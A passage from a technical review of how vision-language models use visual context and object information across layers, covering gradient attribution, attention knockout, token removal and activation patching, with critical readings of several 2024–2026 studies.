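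Self-repair is a related problem in which the second route becomes active only after the first one fails. Suppose one head adds $h = 1$ to the logit for the correct answer, and a later head adds $\max(0,\, 0.8 - h)$. The later head normally adds 0, and a small change in $h$ does not alter that, so the gradient with respect to $h$ and the gradient-weighted score are both 1. If the first head is removed, the later one adds 0.8, and the logit falls by only 0.2. Here the gradient describes the normal computation better than the removal does. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that self-repair may explain the negative scores they found in some of the last layers of both robot models, but they did not test this.

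Only layers after the removed part can compensate for it, and an early layer has more layers after it. Removal may therefore understate the role of early layers in particular, so its error can also depend on depth. To detect self-repair, researchers can remove the part while holding later components at their outputs from the original run. In the example, the later head then stays inactive and the logit falls by the full 1.

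## Changing the scene or the object in the picture

An experimenter can also alter the scene or the object in a photograph and record whether the model's answer changes, which requires no access to the model's layers. This can show whether the model relies on the scene at all, but not at what depth the model uses it. If the answer never depends on the scene, a peak in the scene's depth curve needs some other explanation.

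### Objects that do not fit the scene

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* begins with 1,862 photographs of places such as kitchens and offices, each with a known target object. An image generator replaces the target with another object of similar real-world size. The new object's name has low, medium or high similarity to the scene's name, as measured by word embeddings. As a control, the generator also replaces the target with a new object of the same kind. Six models then name the object at that location: KOSMOS-2, Molmo-7B, xGen-MM-Phi3, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. In some trials, random noise at one of two levels covers the target, the context (here, the rest of the picture) or both.

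When the target was clear, the models together named about 80% of original objects and same-kind replacements, 50% of well-fitting replacements, and 40% of those with a medium or low fit. The largest drop is between same-kind replacements and different objects that suit the scene. This drop is probably due more to the new objects, which may be harder to paint or name, than to the scene.

The published figures for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B make it possible to separate the two influences. They include results for VISIONS, a smaller set of staged photographs with no painted-in objects. The table gives the percentage of correct names at the higher noise level.

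| Target object | No noise | Noise on context | Noise on target | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 84.7 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| Same-kind replacement | 85.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| High-fit replacement | 51.8 | 49.0 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Low-fit replacement | 37.6 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| VISIONS, fits the scene | 37.9 | 33.0 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| VISIONS, does not fit | 22.7 | 22.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

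Adding noise to the target object removes most of the correct answers, while adding noise to the scene around it never changes accuracy by more than five points. This suggests that the model relies far more on the object than on the scene.

Without noise, the model named high-fit replacements 14.2 points more often than low-fit ones. Heavy noise on the scene reduced this gap only to 11.3 points, and the corresponding gap in VISIONS fell from 15.2 to 10.9. Most of the apparent effect of scene fit remains when the scene is barely visible, so it may come from differences between the objects themselves. But some information about the scene may have survived the noise, since the model still named a fifth of the original objects when the noise covered the whole picture.

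COOCo concludes that a scene helps models name an obscured object that fits it and distracts them from one that doesn't. If a clear scene helps, accuracy should be higher with noise on the target alone than with noise on everything. In VISIONS, accuracy was 7.3% with noise on the target alone and 0.9% with noise on everything. But the advantage was under three points for the original photographs, and the clear scene lowered accuracy for same-kind replacements. Over all six models, the clear scene helped with both original and same-kind objects at the higher noise level. This is reasonable evidence that the scene can help, but the effect is small and depends on the pictures.

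The study also finds that correct answers are closer in meaning to the scene's name when noise covers the target than when the target is clear. A correct answer is by definition close to the target's own name, so this shift means only that the obscured objects the model still names correctly tend to be typical of their scenes. It isn't enough to show that the model relies on the scene when it can't see the target clearly. Something similar happens in COOCo when noise covers the scene as well.

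Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, also found that unusual settings make recognition harder. They tested 18 vision-language models and two object detectors on objects that appear where one wouldn't expect them, or are missing where one would. In these cases, models overlooked objects that were present and reported ones that weren't.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted cut-out objects onto photographs from which they had removed the original object. They tested 35 vision models, most of them image classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar object-background pairs than for the most similar ones. The decline was steady when similarity was measured with distances derived from visual classifiers, but distances from WordNet (a dictionary-like network of word meanings) or from CLIP's text embeddings gave curves of a different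 shape. COOCo uses word embeddings, which may partly explain why its medium- and low-fit objects were about equally hard to name.

### Attention to the target

For LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, COOCo also computes the ratio of total attention on the target to total attention on the context. This ratio was higher when the model named the object correctly, and it was highest in layers 7 to 15. COOCo takes this as a sign that critical semantic processing occurs in the middle layers, and cites Zhang and colleagues' work on information flow in support.

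However, layers 7 to 15 belong to the image encoder, while Zhang and colleagues studied the decoder. The calculation first averages the decoder's attention over all its layers, which gives each visual token a single weight. It then spreads those weights over the picture using the attention maps of one encoder layer at a time, so only the encoder layer varies along the curve. The encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so the peak can't show when the model attends to the target to answer it.

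The link between attention and success also reverses when conditions are compared. The model attended most to low-fit objects but named them least often. Within a condition, object size could produce the link, since a larger object covers more of the attention map and is presumably easier to name.

### Inferring the scene from one object

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) took 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs and replaced everything around each object with grey. In separate prompts, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B to choose the scene from eight options, classify the scene as indoors or outdoors, and choose the object's name from eight options.

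With the full photograph, both models identified the right scene at least 96% of the time. With only the object, LLaVA scored 58.6% and InternVL 53.4%. Many of the errors were reasonable, because an object such as a window belongs to several kinds of room. When Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object occurs in their data, the scores rose to 85.5% and 84.7%. On classifying scenes as indoor or outdoor, the models scored 93.8% and 85.0%.

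The result that bears on staged processing comes from the trials in which a model chose the wrong name for the object.

| Percentage correct from the object alone | LLaVA | InternVL | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, object named correctly | 65.6 | 60.4 | 12.5 |
| Scene, object misnamed | 41.8 | 31.0 | 12.5 |
| Indoor or outdoor, object named correctly | 96.0 | 90.6 | 50 |
| Indoor or outdoor, object misnamed | 88.7 | 67.1 | 50 |

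Both models identified the scene far more often than chance even when they misnamed the object. A model that strictly identified the object first and then derived the scene from it should not be able to do this. Each wrong name on the list was an object typical of a different scene, so such a model should answer "bedroom" after mistaking a stove for a bed, and its scene accuracy on misnamed objects should be around or below chance.

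The result counts against the idea that the model must settle the object's identity before it can identify the scene. A looser version of that order could still be true. The model answers each prompt in a separate pass, so it may recognise an object in one pass and misname it in another. It may also recognise something as kitchen equipment, which is enough to identify the scene, without determining which piece it is.

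The result also does not establish the reverse order, in which a model must determine the scene before it can name the object. When LLaVA named the object correctly, it still chose the wrong scene 34.4% of the time, and InternVL did so 39.6% of the time. Accepting any plausible scene lowers these figures to about 10%, but they should be zero if naming the object depended on first getting the scene right. Both models may derive the two answers in parallel from the same visual features, which would explain why the answers tend to be correct together but are not always.

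The effect of the background on naming is harder to interpret. Removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% and lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. But the prompt for the full photograph didn't specify which object to name, and the wrong options came from other scenes, so a model could often choose the right name because it suited the room, without identifying the target.

### Comparisons with people

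These studies build on research into how people see scenes. According to the review *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context*, people identify objects faster and more accurately in their original scene than out of context. COOCo cites Bar and others for the influence of expectations based on context. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) listed five relations between an object and its setting: it blocks the view of what is behind it, rests on something, is likely to occur there, has a usual position and has a familiar size. COOCo mainly disrupts the likelihood relation, because the replacement object is in the same place as the original and is similar in size.

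The single-object experiment follows *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* (Wiesmann and Võ, 2023). Participants in that study saw a single object and chose the right scene from 16 categories 73.3% of the time. They correctly judged whether the scene was indoor or outdoor 96.6% of the time. People did better with objects they considered common in a scene and specific to it. Vilas and colleagues found that statistical versions of these properties also predict whether a model infers the scene.

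These similarities may only mean that people and models have learned which objects occur where. They are weak evidence about the order of processing, even in people. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, describe two accounts that both predict better recognition in context. In one, the brain processes object and scene in parallel, then combines the results. In the other, scene information feeds back into the areas that process the object.

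To tell these accounts apart, they disrupted particular brain areas with magnetic pulses at set times after a picture appeared. Disrupting a scene area at 160–200 milliseconds impaired recognition of blurred objects in scenes, but not of clear objects shown alone. Disrupting an object area impaired recognition most at 260–300 milliseconds for objects in scenes and at 160–200 milliseconds for objects alone. This favours feedback, though activity circulating within the object area could also explain the late effect. Average accuracy was almost the same for the two kinds of picture (76.7% and 75.8%), so it could not have shown the difference in timing.

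The sphere task has the same limitation. Swapping the colours of the sphere and the cube changes the correct answer from P to I. Swapping the letters in the text does the same, and making both swaps restores P. A model that gets all four versions right must be using both the picture and the text, but look-up and binding predict the same four answers.

In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) asked models to list objects in a picture and their uses from the perspective of, for example, a chef or a wheelchair user. In an earlier version, Farzulla inferred from the differing answers that models process meaning first, but withdrew this claim in the revision because "Output behavior does not identify internal order".

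The evidence for the persona effect was also weak. In the older Qwen data, 363 of 3,213 answers were empty lists, which the analysis had counted as sharing no words with any other answer. In a new experiment with 48 pictures, changing the persona altered Qwen3.5-9B's answers only slightly more than rewording the prompt did, and the difference was borderline. For a LLaVA model, rewording the prompt altered the answers more than changing the persona did.

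### Varying context and object independently

A two-factor experiment changes the context and the object separately and together, and then compares the effects with the depth curves. Let $m_{co}$ be the logit of the original answer minus that of a fixed alternative, where $c$ and $o$ are 1 if the context and the object are the original ones and 0 if the experimenter has replaced them. For each item $i$, the effects of replacing the context and the object are

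$$C_i = m_{11} - m_{01}, \qquad O_i = m_{11} - m_{10}$$

and the interaction is $m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$. An interaction of zero means that replacing the context has the same effect whichever object is present.

The next step is to compute the gradient scores $S_i^{\ell}$ of both token groups on the original input and, at each layer, to fit

$$C_i = \alpha^{\ell} + \beta^{\ell} S_i^{\ell}(\text{context}) + \gamma^{\ell} S_i^{\ell}(\text{object}) + \text{error}$$

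with a matching equation for $O_i$. If the context curve reflects reliance on the context, $\beta^{\ell}$ should be clearly positive around the curve's peak, and the context score should predict $C_i$ better than $O_i$. Suppose instead that the curve peaks at layer 20, but items with high scores there are no more sensitive to a change of scene than items with low scores. The peak would then be poor evidence that the model relies on the context. Working item by item also prevents a mixture of context-only and object-only questions from passing as a two-step process.

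Some confounds could produce a spurious match between attribution scores and the effects of changing the picture. Probability gradients are large when a model is undecided, which is also when almost any change to the picture can alter the answer. Computing both the scores and the effects from logit differences reduces this problem. The analysis also needs to account for object size.

The two factors are also harder to vary independently inside the model than in the picture. Vilas and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same object's visual tokens with and without the surrounding scene. The average cosine similarity across layers was only 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. Replacing the scene therefore also changes the object tokens, and part of the context's effect may reach the answer through them. Researchers could measure this change for each item and add it to the equation.

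Nobody appears to have run the whole test on a multimodal language model, but parts of it exist. Bersch and colleagues provide materials for the first half, with 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects that make about 14 million combinations, plus pictures with only the object or only the background. Vilas and colleagues ran a version of the second half. They found that models answered correctly more often when the object tokens changed less after the scene was removed, even after controlling for object size. The difference between correct and incorrect trials was largest in the late layers of LLaVA and the middle layers of InternVL.

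Bersch and colleagues also split depth curves by outcome in the image classifier ViT-B/16. When the classifier was right, patches favouring the object's class overtook those favouring the background's class only in the last block. When it was wrong, the two stayed balanced or the background led. In one group of errors, many patches identified the object, but the token the model uses for its final decision moved away from it in the last layer. Bersch and colleagues selected this group for having object evidence in the patches and a wrong final answer, so the curves had to end far apart. It is more informative that the curves moved together towards the object until the block before.

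## Blocking attention and removing tokens at chosen layers

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen tokens at chosen layers and measures how the answer changes. Unlike a gradient, it shows what the model does when the connection is removed entirely, so it is the most direct test of the claim that a model uses a group of tokens at a particular depth.

### One knockout in the sphere task

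Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.90 (the numbers in this example are invented). A researcher wants to know whether the word "sphere" in the question takes information from the picture around layer 10. The receiver is then the word "sphere", the source is the sphere's 50 visual tokens, and the window might be the nine layers from 6 to 14. In every head of those layers, the researcher sets the receiver's score for each source token to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights on those tokens become exactly zero, and the softmax shares the freed attention among the other tokens. If the probability of P falls to 0.54, the relative change is

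$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} = \frac{0.54 - 0.90}{0.90} = -40\%$$

Sliding the window along one layer at a time and repeating the run gives a depth curve.

A fall of 40% is close to the largest one could expect here. Choosing between P and I, a model with no information about the picture would give P an average probability of about 0.5, a fall of 44%. Curves for two-option questions therefore stay well above −100%, so researchers can't compare their heights directly with those for open questions.

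A knockout can also raise the probability, as in the earlier example of a head with two tokens, because the freed attention goes elsewhere.

The choice of receiver can help to separate look-up from binding. Both accounts require the word "sphere" to attend to the picture, but only binding also requires the two sentences to do so. If blocking the sentences from attending to the picture at every layer reduced the model's accuracy to chance, that would favour binding. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, since a model that normally uses binding might use look-up instead.

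### Relay through question tokens

Suppose attention carries the colour from the visual tokens to the word "sphere" at layer 10, and from there to the answer position at layer 18. If this is the only route, knockouts should give the following results.

| Receiver | Source | Blocked layers | Correct-answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Sphere's visual tokens | All | Unchanged |
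| "sphere" | Sphere's visual tokens | 6–14 | Falls |
| "sphere" | Sphere's visual tokens | 16–24 | Unchanged |
| Answer position | "sphere" | 6–14 | Unchanged |
| Answer position | "sphere" | 14–22 | Falls |

Someone who ran only the first of these would conclude that the model ignores the sphere.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 40-layer model. They used six types of question about photographs, averaging about 920 examples each, and kept only those the model answered correctly. Blocking the answer position's attention to the image had a negligible effect for most types and a slight effect for open questions about an object's attributes. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30% for one type, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking the question's attention to the image lowered that probability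 by about 60% on average in windows centred on layers 0 to 4. A second drop occurred around layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the six types and less for the other two. Three other LLaVA models behaved similarly.

The same thing happens with video. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models a video and two nearly identical Italian descriptions, one of them false. They compared the probabilities the models gave each description as a response. Adding the reported changes to the original accuracies gives these approximate percentages.

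| Model and type of question | Nothing blocked | Response can't attend to video | Prompt text can't attend to video | No video at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 67 | 67 | 55 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 81 | 81 | 66 | 62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 68 | 67 | 57 | 55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 81 | 81 | 68 | 66 |

Blocking the prompt text removes at least four-fifths of the video's benefit, while blocking the direct route removes almost none. This confirms in other models the kind of relay that Abhinandan and colleagues could only infer.

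Within the prompt, the two candidate descriptions relayed most of the video information. The instruction "Choose the correct description" relayed very little, presumably because it contains nothing to look for in the video. Nouns were among the words in the descriptions that mattered most, and verbs mattered more when the question was about the order of events. Knockout results on those questions are hard to interpret because accuracy was below 50% even with nothing blocked, partly because the models were strongly biased toward certain time words.

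### Removing the object's tokens

A researcher can also remove the tokens themselves instead of blocking a connection. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this before the decoder's first layer by replacing selected visual tokens with an average visual token. They used an average to give the replacement a typical norm, since visual tokens tend to have much larger norms than text tokens. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's originally correct identifications that became incorrect after the replacement.

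| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (13) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest integrated gradients (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The object's location predicted which tokens mattered to the model's answers better than integrated gradients did. The comparison is fairest for yes/no questions, because Neo and colleagues computed the gradients for the answer "Yes" to those questions and reused the ranking for the other two question types. Their selection of pictures also favoured location, because they kept only those in which covering the object with noise made the model miss it.

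Adding the adjacent tokens more than doubled the damage. A tight box around an object therefore leaves out tokens that help identify it, and a depth curve for "object tokens" defined this way will attribute part of the object's influence to the context.

Removing an object's tokens at the input can't show at which layer the model uses them, so Neo and colleagues also ran attention knockouts on their 100 open questions. They blocked attention from the answer position to the object's tokens and the tokens next to them. The effect was largest in layers 15 to 24, where performance fell by 18%. They concluded that the model takes information about the object directly from its visual tokens in the middle to late layers.

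Their own results suggest that this is only part of the process. Removing the object and adjacent tokens reduced correct answers to these questions by 87%, but blocking the direct route at every layer reduced them by only 33%. So on roughly half of the questions, enough information about the object must have reached the answer position through other tokens. Later work has mainly revised this part of the account, by testing whether the question tokens receive this information.

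### Two routes at once

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) tested both routes in InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, by asking it to "describe the image". They scored each description generated with attention blocked from 0 to 1, by how well its objects matched those in the original description. Descriptions that should have matched scored only about 0.8, because the language model that compared them made some errors. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the score was 0.4, so the tokens of the request had stored enough information to name the main objects. When the request could not attend to the image but the generated words could, the score was zero.

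In Kaduri and colleagues' examples, the model's output was an apology stating that it had no access to images, rather than a vague or mistaken description. The request's tokens may have lost only the information that an image was present, in which case the model would refuse however well it could use the image directly. Kaduri and colleagues instead take the zero as confirmation that the request holds an essential, compressed representation of the image.

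The 0.4 is better evidence of stored content. To find out what kind of content was stored, Kaduri and colleagues also asked further yes/no questions that the model had to answer using only the stored tokens of the original request. Accuracy was 73.5% for questions about the scene but 46.7% for both colour and counting, no better than guessing. With the full image, accuracy was 83.5% for the scene, 86.7% for colour and 81.7% for counting. The request's tokens seem to store the general character of the picture and few details of its objects. A request that named an object might store more about it.

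According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier studies pointed to different mechanisms, and models have two pathways for visual information that back each other up. If so, the effect of blocking one pathway understates its normal role. Even if blocking it has no effect, the model may still use that pathway when it is available.

### General information and the object

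Zhang and colleagues also divided the visual tokens into those whose patches contained an object mentioned in the question and all the others, then blocked the question's attention to each group in turn. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early fall in probability, and blocking the object's patches accounted for most of the second fall, around layer 10. They based the best-known claim about stages in these models on this comparison, proposing that general information reaches the question tokens before details of the relevant objects.

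This is close to the comparison of context and object tokens that the depth curves are meant to make, with "context" meaning the surrounding scene. It supports the use claim for both groups, at different depths, which no attention curve does. It doesn't establish the dependence claim, because the second transfer may not need the first.

The word "general" is also an interpretation. The object usually covers a small part of a photograph, so the other group contains far more tokens, and blocking more tokens can do more damage regardless of what they contain. In Neo and colleagues' experiments, replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, but replacing 250 made it miss a quarter of the objects. Blocking a random subset of the other patches, the same size as the object's group, would show how much of the early fall comes from the number of tokens blocked. The reversal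 at layer 10 is more convincing because the smaller group has the larger effect.

The early fall for the other patches was also weaker in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the first transfer varies in strength even within one model family.

### Knockout over a whole response

Longer answers require a different measure. The probability of a full response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, point out that if each token in a 125-token response becomes 5% less likely, the response as a whole becomes 99.8% less likely. They take the $L$-th root of the probability, where $L$ is the number of tokens, before computing the relative change:

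$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\hat p^{\,1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

Here $p$ and $\hat p$ are the probabilities of the response without and with the knockout. The example now gives −5%.

Because of the root, a small $\Delta$ can mean either a slight effect on every token or a severe effect on a few. If a knockout makes 5 of a caption's 100 tokens ten times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged, $\Delta$ is only −11%, although those 5 may be the only ones that depend on the image. Saporita and colleagues partly address this by scoring individual words. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, "near" lost 55% of its probability when the text could not attend to the image, while "of" lost 2%.

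They applied the measure to three models reading text in photographs, writing captions, and reasoning about charts. In LLaVA-1.5, information moved from the image to the text in two stages, as Zhang and colleagues had found on other questions. Qwen2.5-VL had a single stage in the middle layers. Llama 3.2-Vision also had a single stage, starting at its first cross-attention layers. It starts there partly because of the model's design, which keeps the image outside the text sequence and lets the model access it only at cross-attention layers.

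The direct route from the image to the last position mattered more than it did for Zhang and colleagues' short questions. For reading text and for captions, blocking the last position's attention to the image lowered the probability in all three models, in layers after most of the transfer to the text tokens. Saporita and colleagues suggest that these tasks require fine detail throughout the response. When they supplied a model's finished reasoning about a chart and tested only the final answer, blocking the text's attention to the image had much less effect, since the reasoning already contained what the model needed.

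Gupta and colleagues also applied knockout to other parts of the prompt. In the task of naming a fruit and then solving a puzzle, blocking attention to the instruction just after LLaVA-OneVision-7B had named the fruit reduced the proportion of responses that went on to answer the puzzle from 83.9% to 0.2%. The model evidently attends again to the instruction to determine its next step, which is good evidence that it uses context in the sense of a rule.

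In the same runs, accuracy on the fruit rose from 64.9% to 70.7%, but the blocking can't have caused this rise because it began after the model had written the fruit's name. The unblocked figure is probably not quite comparable with the others, perhaps because about 6% of unblocked responses did not count as answering the fruit question. Gains of about six points elsewhere in the study, such as those from blocking the prompt's first token, may have the same cause.

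### What a window of layers can locate

Researchers block several layers together because a model can often get the same information at a neighbouring layer, but this makes the results less precise. A nine-layer window centred on layer $c$ covers layers $c-4$ to $c+4$, so a single indispensable layer $m$ lowers the curve at every centre from $m-4$ to $m+4$. Zhang and colleagues' first fall, at centres 0 to 4, would therefore appear even if only the first layer mattered. They obtained similar trends with other window widths, so the order of the two falls is probably correct, but "layers 0 to 4" refers to the window centres, and the transfer may happen in a different range of layers.

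A window of the same width also covers a larger share of a shallower model. Saporita and colleagues used nine layers for every model, which is 23% of LLaVA-1.5-13B and 32% of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If Qwen had two indispensable layers at the same relative depths as layers 0 and 10 in LLaVA, they would be layers 0 and 7, and the drops from blocking them would overlap. The window width could therefore partly explain why LLaVA shows two stages and Qwen shows one, but not why the transfer in Qwen starts later.

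Even when attention is blocked in ten layers, the model may still read the information in other layers. The next table shows how much performance fell when Neo and colleagues blocked the answer position's attention in three non-overlapping windows of layers, and then in all layers at once.

| Source (percentage lost) | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–31 | Sum | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
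| Object and adjacent tokens | 0 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 33 |
| All other visual tokens | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 18 |

Blocking attention to the object at all layers lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from blocking each of the three windows separately. This suggests that when one window is blocked, the answer position can partly recover the missing information in another. For the rest of the image, the separate losses add up to the loss from blocking all layers. With only 100 questions, the difference is about a dozen answers, but it would bias a comparison of the two groups, because single-window results would understate the object's effect and not that of its surroundings. Self-repair by later components would add to the problem.

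### States that do not occur in normal use

Like deleting tokens, blocking attention causes some errors by putting the model in an unfamiliar state rather than by removing information. In Gupta and colleagues' smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, blocking only the current token's attention to the image lowered accuracy on the fruit from 65.1% to 6.4%. Blocking the intermediate tokens' attention to the image as well removed more information, yet accuracy was higher, at 31.1%. When only the current token was blocked, the model more often denied that there was a fruit or borrowed a noun from the puzzle, producing answers such as "fruit in the image is money".

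A correct answer under knockout also does not prove that visual information got through. LLaVA-OneVision-7B tended to guess apple or banana, which was sometimes right. The Qwen models sometimes recovered after the block, denying the correct fruit and then naming it, as in "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges". The scoring counted these answers as correct.

The problem is greater when researchers set vectors to zero. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) zeroed all visual tokens at one layer at a time in seven models and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Zeroing them at certain early layers almost destroyed performance, while zeroing them beyond layers 18 to 20 had little effect. But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and ViP-LLaVA, accuracy fell again at one deep layer, around layer 29. The paper calls this a "review", in which the model uses the image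 again before answering.

Loss of information can't easily explain the second fall. Once all the visual tokens are zero, later layers have nothing to rebuild the image from, so zeroing at layer 25 removes everything that zeroing at layer 29 removes, and more. If zeroing at layer 25 does no harm, zeroing at layer 29 should do none either, unless the experiment restored the original vectors after the chosen layer.

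One possible explanation is a side effect of the zeros. Unlike a blocked token, a zeroed token still takes part in the softmax, typically with a score of about 0. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens. If a head gives one text token a score of 4 and ignores all other text, that token receives only $e^4/(e^4+576)$, or about 9%, of the attention, and the rest goes to zero vectors. Zeroing could therefore take most of the attention away from text at layers where heads attend to text with moderate scores. Attention in the unaltered LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next also changes at layer 29, but that alone doesn't show that the models use the image again. Blocking attention to the visual tokens at that layer, without zeroing them, would be a better test.

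### Where the studies disagree about depth

Dividing layer numbers by the number of layers makes the results easier to compare.

| Source | Model | Intervention | Where it mattered most | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Question can't attend to other patches | Windows at layers 0–4 | First 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Question can't attend to object patches | Windows near layer 10 | About 25% |
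| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answer position can't attend to object tokens | Layers 15–24 | 47–75% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Image available only in some layers | Layers 20–40 sufficed | 25–50% |

The two results for the object, at about 25% and at 47–75%, involve different receivers, so both could be true of one model. The type of question probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues' questions usually name the object, as in "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", so information about the door can accumulate early at the word "door". Neo and colleagues asked questions such as "What is on the bed?", which don't name the object, so the answer position is more likely to draw information directly from the image.

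The results for the earliest layers are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues saw the largest drop when they blocked attention in these layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B. Kaduri and colleagues blocked InternVL2-76B's access to the image in every layer except 20 to 40, and its descriptions still scored 0.75 to 0.81, about as high as their measure allows. So that model does not need early access to the image for that task. Describing an image freely may require less visual detail than answering a precise question, or the larger model may use the image in later layers. Testing both models on the same questions would distinguish these explanations.

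Testa and colleagues report that the effects of blocking attention appear mainly in middle to late layers, but this is weak evidence of when information moves from the video to the text. They blocked attention at all layers at once and used the logit lens to see at which layer the preference between the two descriptions changed. Information that reached the text at layer 5 might not affect that preference until layer 22.

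Song and colleagues found that removing visual tokens in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL hardly affected its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Using the same model and dataset, Saporita and colleagues found that blocking the last position's attention to the image in the final layers lowered the probability of the response. The results may differ because one study measured accuracy and the other measured probability. If the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.95 to 0.65, it falls by 32% in relative terms, but the answer is still the most likely one, so accuracy does not change. In that case, the late layers would be using the image to raise the probability of an answer that the model would have given anyway.

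## Testing whether one step depends on an earlier one

Knockout can show that a model depends on the picture around one layer and on the text around another, but not that the later step uses the earlier one's result. The two steps could run in parallel, finish at different layers and combine only when the model adds up the scores for the possible answers.

For example, if the letter P were printed on the sphere and the text also named the sphere's item directly, a model could read the letter from the picture by layer 12 and from the text by layer 20. Its depth curves could look the same as those of colour look-up. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to interfere with the earlier step and see what changes afterwards.

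### Breaking one step and restoring the next

The researcher changes the result of the supposed earlier step and checks whether the result of the later step, the search, changes too. For example, they might make the word "sphere" carry red instead of green after layer 12. They then keep the changed colour but restore the search's original result. If the colour affects the answer only through the search, the answer returns to P. The researcher makes these changes with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another.

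| Score for P minus score for I (invented numbers) | Colour look-up | Two separate readings |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 4 | 4 |
| Result at layer 12 changed | −4 | 0 |
| Letter found in the text at layer 20 after the change | I | P |
| Layer 12 changed, layer 20 restored | 4 | 0 |

With $m$ for the score difference, the share of the effect that passes through the later step is

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

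This value is 1 for look-up and 0 for separate readings. A value in between would suggest that the earlier step also affects the answer by another route. Researchers call this kind of calculation mediation analysis.

The restored part has to be narrow, because restoring enough of the model brings the answer back whichever account is true. Changes that are too broad have the same problem. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced the hidden states at every position of one layer, which shifted 60 to 84% of answers in nine models from what the picture showed to what the model would otherwise expect. But the remaining layers then receive only the other run's states, so the same shift should occur whichever layer is replaced. Replacing only the text positions changed 0 to 2% of answers.

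According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. If either the picture or the text is enough for the answer, restoring one of them brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. If the answer needs both, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one removes the answer. Neither result shows the order in which the model uses the picture and the text.

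Results can also depend on the metric and on how researchers corrupt the input, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in text models.

### A complete test in Qwen3-VL

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" To answer, the model has to find the panel with the star and then read its letter.

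The researchers patched between runs with different pictures and questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch might carry would produce a different letter. If a patch carried the other run's finished answer, the model would give that run's letter. If it carried only the location of the other run's panel, the model would give the letter at that location in the patched run's picture.

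Patching the answer position up to layer 20 left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. Patching at layers 23 to 29 transferred the location, and patching from layer 30 onward transferred the finished letter in at least 95% of cases.

The location comes from 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21, which match the word "star" to a panel. Replacing their outputs with those from the other run made the model read the letter at the other run's location in 85.9% of cases. Replacing the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. Another 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the location to the answer position.

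Gandikota and colleagues kept the binding heads changed but let the relay heads read the original values, and the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. When they let only the relay heads read the changed word in an otherwise unaltered run, the model gave the changed answer in 89.0% of cases. So for this task and model, reading the letter does depend on a location the model found earlier, and almost all of that location's influence passes through the relay heads. The researchers chose the heads for having these effects, but measured the results on 500 pairs they had not used to choose them.

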